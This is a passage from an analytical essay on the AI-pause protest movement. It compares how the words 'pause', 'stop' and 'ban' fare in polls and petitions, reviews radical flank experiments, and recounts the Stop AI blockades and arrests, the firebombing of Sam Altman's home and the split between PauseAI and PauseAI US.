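A pollster could measure the effect of the word by describing the same policy, including its threshold and exit condition, to every respondent and randomly calling it a "pause", a "stop" or a "ban". A search found no published experiment of this kind.

The closest evidence on how the choice of word affects public support is from 2023. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about that spring's open letter and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% said yes. Later that month, YouGov split a new sample into three groups. Support was 58% among those given no introduction, 61% among those given the supporters' arguments and 60% among those given both sides' arguments. The arguments made little difference, but every group was asked about a "pause", so the results don't show whether "stop" would have changed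 support.

The missing experiment, a poll comparing support for each wording, would be cheap to run. If support is around 60%, a pollster needs about 1,500 people per wording, or 4,500 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A second version could keep the word fixed and vary the condition for resuming AI development, which may well matter more than the word.

### Signatures and politicians

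More people have signed the 2025 call for a prohibition than the 2023 call for a pause. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives over 33,700 signatures for the 2023 letter, and PauseAI's newsletter gives 108,738 for the prohibition statement by November 2025. This more than threefold difference doesn't show that "prohibition" is the better word. AI was far more familiar by 2025, and the later statement had signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to publicise it. It also applied only to superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped laboratories from training the next generation of ordinary chatbots. Many of the signatories may have liked both words. PauseAI described the prohibition as "closely aligned" with its own statement, and many of its members signed.

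Politicians have not settled on one word either. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar used both words in their bill. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, asked in November 2026 for "a pause on advanced AI development" and "a ban on artificial superintelligence" in the same sentence. The campaign group WeMove Europe has a petition for a "temporary pause", although PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" in 2025.

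Ansari's remark appears in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), an article by David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI. Krueger argued that American voters want a pause on AI itself, and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. His "hardwired" pause would halt production of the chips used to train AI and replace them with chips that can only run approved models. A government could not easily reverse this, so it might last longer in practice than a ban that exists only in law.

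Krueger's electoral evidence is mostly about data centres, which house AI chips. By his count, 40 of 41 ballot measures on them went against the industry. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after calling for a moratorium on building them, and Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire adopted a similar call and kept her seat. Using the word "moratorium" evidently did not prevent candidates from winning. But a voter can oppose a local data centre because of electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence. Krueger also cites polls showing support for a pause across party lines, which are better evidence for his claim than the ballot measures.

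### Why PauseAI and Stop AI are a poor comparison

PauseAI's greater size does not necessarily show that "pause" recruits better than "stop". The table sorts real campaigns by what they demand and whether they break the law.

| | Lawful tactics | Unlawful tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | PauseAI's marches and lobbying; WeMove Europe's petition; the 2025 prohibition statement, which has an exit condition | No clear example; some PauseAI members favoured sit-ins in 2024, but its leaders refused |
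| **Permanent ban** | The superintelligence half of the Sanders–Casar bill | Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI |

PauseAI and Stop AI differ in both their demands and their tactics, so the difference in their size cannot show which matters more. Many people who would march for a permanent ban may not be willing to go to jail for one. The Sanders–Casar bill pairs a ban with lawful tactics, but a bill has no members to count.

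PauseAI is also older, has paid staff and works in many countries, while Stop AI is based in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many potential recruits work for AI companies or know someone who does. Comparing PauseAI with a lawful group that campaigned for a permanent ban in the same cities, on a similar budget, would be a much fairer test of how the choice of word affects recruitment and public support.

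## Dealing with the other group: disruption, violence and public distance

The public will judge a campaigner's demand, whether to pause or stop AI, partly by other groups that seem to want the same thing. Because of arrests, threats and a firebombing since 2025, PauseAI and Stop AI have had to decide what to say about each other. The underlying problem is what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones.

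Disruptive protest by one group can raise or lower support for a more moderate one. Someone who has just read about activists chaining an office shut may find a group with placards and a petition reasonable by comparison, or may decide that everyone who protests against AI is dangerous.

### What experiments on other movements found

Nobody appears to have published a radical flank experiment on AI protest, so the evidence comes from animal rights and climate campaigns. Most of these studies cover only tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) varied tactics and demands separately, so it is the most useful for comparing "pause" with "stop".

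In the first experiment, 1,116 participants read about two animal rights groups. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins or blocked offices, threw blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second group was moderate and was described the same way in every version. A second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used climate groups. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, instead of phasing it out of cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

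The table gives the average support for the second, moderate group.

| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

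Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in one experiment and 3.8 in the other. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the climate experiment, participants also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI a little, but its call for a permanent ban would not make a pause look more reasonable.

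The radical group itself lost much of its support in the animal rights experiment. Radical tactics, which included blood and blockades, cut its support from 3.94 to 2.99, while the radical demand for a total ban cut it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice as much. Stop AI's demand for a ban may also reduce its support, though the gap between better farms and no farms is wider than the gap between a long pause and a ban. Neither experiment compared a temporary halt with a permanent one.

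Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast more likely, as Simpson and his co-authors acknowledge. People who hear about one group's blockade in March and the other's petition in June may mix the groups up.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

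The survey had no control group, because the researchers could not keep comparable people from hearing about the protests. A UN climate summit also took place during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab, which ran the survey, argues that the summit cannot fully explain the results, since awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. The study has no bearing on radical demands, because its questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, treats the policies it asks about as demands that both organisations share.

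Other experiments have not consistently found this benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French adults in which a more moderate group gained nothing from extreme protests. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that moderates gained in a British experiment but not in an American one.

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, may explain some of the disagreement. A radical flank increased support for the moderate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. This is the best evidence that PauseAI is right to keep its distance from Stop AI, although the experiment covered only one country and concerned a different cause.

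Findings are also mixed on whether disruption harms the cause itself. The French participants became less willing to support climate policies, and their support fell more when the protest was more extreme. In one of the protests, activists occupied an office building, which is close to what Stop AI does. But in a German experiment, Joly found that people disliked obstruction without turning against the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from Australia and Britain.

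News coverage may matter more than any of these effects. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that British newspapers wrote far more about Just Stop Oil than about larger, less disruptive groups, but mostly about the disruption. Articles mentioning it fell most often under "civil unrest" and "crime". If reporters treat AI blockades the same way, many readers will never learn whether the protesters wanted a pause or a ban.

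### Blocked doors and hunger strikes

In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The same month a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Transformer also lists an April event where a protester shouted at Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter. Many people at such events already worry about AI, and PauseAI would like to win them over.

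PauseAI was much warmer about the hunger strikes that September. Reichstadter was fasting outside Anthropic when the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, where Denys Sheremet soon joined him. In its newsletter, PauseAI wrote that it was "not behind these hunger strikes" and found it hard to know which tactics work best, but had "a huge amount of respect" for the strikers. Reichstadter was one of the two men Elmore says she had thrown out, but a hunger strike does not stop anyone from getting to work, so PauseAI could express respect for him without relaxing its rules.

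Stop AI made national news again in November, when an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena. Stop AI wanted him to testify at its members' trial. According to Morgan, the group said the trial would be the first time an ordinary jury was asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

### The OpenAI lockdown

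Later that month a quarrel over wording split Stop AI. Hall, its new leader, wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. The Atlantic reported that on 16 November Kirchner stormed out of a meeting about what to say at a demonstration. Hall says that Kirchner returned that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. He says Kirchner later apologised but told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner's own account is missing. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went to hospital with Hall, who showed the magazine his discharge form.

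Stop AI members called the police the next day, and nothing came of it. On 21 November, after Kirchner missed a court hearing, they found his home unlocked and empty. They called the police again and warned the AI companies. OpenAI then told its staff to stay indoors. WIRED reported a police radio message alleging that he might have bought weapons, but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*, a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest over the missed hearing. He was still missing in July 2026.

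Stop AI handled the danger responsibly, but it ended its public warning with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." An online commenter called this really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. The ending may have been a jab at PauseAI or only a promise to keep campaigning.

PauseAI US condemned the alleged threat and stressed that the two groups were completely separate, but it still had to explain its 2024 protest with Kirchner.

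Stop AI then toned down its message but kept its demand for a permanent ban. It had once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". At its last public event of 2025, a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies. They also began to talk more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

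Goldman reported that Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act", but PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. According to Stop AI, he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone said it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

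*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They suspected she might have helped him. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) also mentions new details about his mental health. The charges against him were still unproven at that point.

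Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. She also criticised a documentary in which Elmore stresses how little time is left, but accepted that Elmore never advocates violence.

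Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He said the Luddites, early nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints, and he fears that ignoring today's critics could have the same result.

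Both could be right. The belief that everyone will soon die gives some people a reason to do desperate things, and a lawful group gives them something else to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the second argument. Some people inside the movement share Weiss-Blatt's worry. After Kirchner disappeared, an adviser to Stop AI publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

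Moreno-Gama may have become more extreme because of what he read in the two forums, or he may have joined them because he was already frightened. PauseAI and Stop AI both warn of extinction, so Weiss-Blatt's criticism applies to both demands, and replacing "stop" with "pause" would not answer it.

### A jail sentence

The 2025 blockades led to a trial in 2026. Kaufmyn, whose case came first, faced misdemeanour charges and was ready to go to jail if it helped spread Stop AI's warning, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, and he was still awaiting trial in February 2026.

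In June a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026). The jurors did not accept that her fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). The district attorney said they had rejected the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end".

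The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which came to about a week in August after credit for time served. "I'm not the one that should be in jail," she said, according to Al Bawaba. News outlets called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been jailed earlier, but over an alleged breach of a court order rather than to serve a sentence.

The jail sentence brought Stop AI coverage as far away as Israel and Jordan. Kaufmyn had told Morgan that she wanted people from all walks of life to resist the companies, through civil disobedience if necessary. A week in jail may inspire some of them, but it also shows other potential recruits that joining could land them in jail.

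### Safeguards and similar names

PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. It checks placards before a protest, rejects any with images such as blood, and assigns one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to trespass or block entrances. Stop AI allows blockades but bans talk of violence on its forum. It expelled Kirchner and reported him to the police.

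These safeguards cover members better than people who only take part online. Moreno-Gama did not have to sign PauseAI US's agreement because he was posting on a public server run by the international body. Reporters nevertheless began asking Elmore about the attack while she was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

The names make such mix-ups likely. An expulsion can also come too late to separate a group from its former member. Kirchner announced that he had left Stop AI before four in the morning on 21 November, yet OpenAI's message to its staff later that day still described him as from StopAI.

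Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain less, and perhaps to lose support, when opponents persuade the public that two groups are the same. Elmore hopes the problem will fade as people learn more about AI and can tell the groups apart. Until then, a new group could avoid some of the confusion by choosing a name that doesn't combine a verb with "AI".

### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

The most confusing names are those of the two organisations called PauseAI, the international organisation and PauseAI US. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the violence and rejected personal attacks as unethical. Around September 2026, the international organisation withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, largely over this issue.

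In its announcement, PauseAI said it criticises what people do and does not attack their character. It said such attacks were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and argued that the movement would not win by vilifying people it wants to bring into discussions. It also believed that AI safety researchers were starting to come round to a pause, and it wanted to make it easy for them to change their minds.

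Elmore had defended her approach in a post. According to a critic's summary, she argued that the situation is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also said that calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

The announcement set off a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky supported the break, though he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons. He wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name to do it. Another commenter said that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg trial" of everyone who works at an AI company, including safety researchers, and that such talk would end any useful cooperation with them.

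Others thought PauseAI had gone too far. Several objected to treating criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people need to judge whether the leaders of AI companies can be trusted. One suggested that an organisation should list the promises a company has broken and let individuals say whom they distrust. This would let PauseAI criticise the companies harshly without making every supporter responsible for a personal insult.

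A commenter who had interviewed Elmore on his online show argued that her bluntness makes it easier for others to speak plainly. Another called this a special case of the radical flank effect. But Simpson's experiments tested tactics and demands, not insults, so they offer little support for that claim. A sceptic added that harsh moral condemnation did not seem to have worked well for animal advocacy, the movement Elmore came from.

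One commenter wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk, had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund's rules barred advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter suspected that this had made PauseAI overcautious. Another proposed that a funder pay Elmore to start a new organisation with a more combative name and give "PauseAI US" to the international body.

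Elmore and PauseAI fell out over how to speak about their opponents, so agreeing on the word "pause" did not keep them together.

### Marching together

Meanwhile, people with different demands were marching together. In March 2026 Stop AI joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race". On 11 July hundreds marched behind a banner with the same slogan from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Photographs by Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, also show a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner. More than one organisation uses that name, so the banner alone does not show which of them, if any, brought it.

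In February, PauseAI UK marched in London with Pull the Plug, a group whose launch Roger Hallam had announced. Hallam is a founder of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, and some of its members were mentoring Stop AI at the time. PauseAI UK could evidently march with people from that tradition as long as the march itself followed PauseAI UK's rules.

"Stop the AI race" suits a joint protest because it leaves open how long the halt should last, so supporters of either demand can march behind it. It would be much less useful in a bill, where legislators would have to choose between the two demands.
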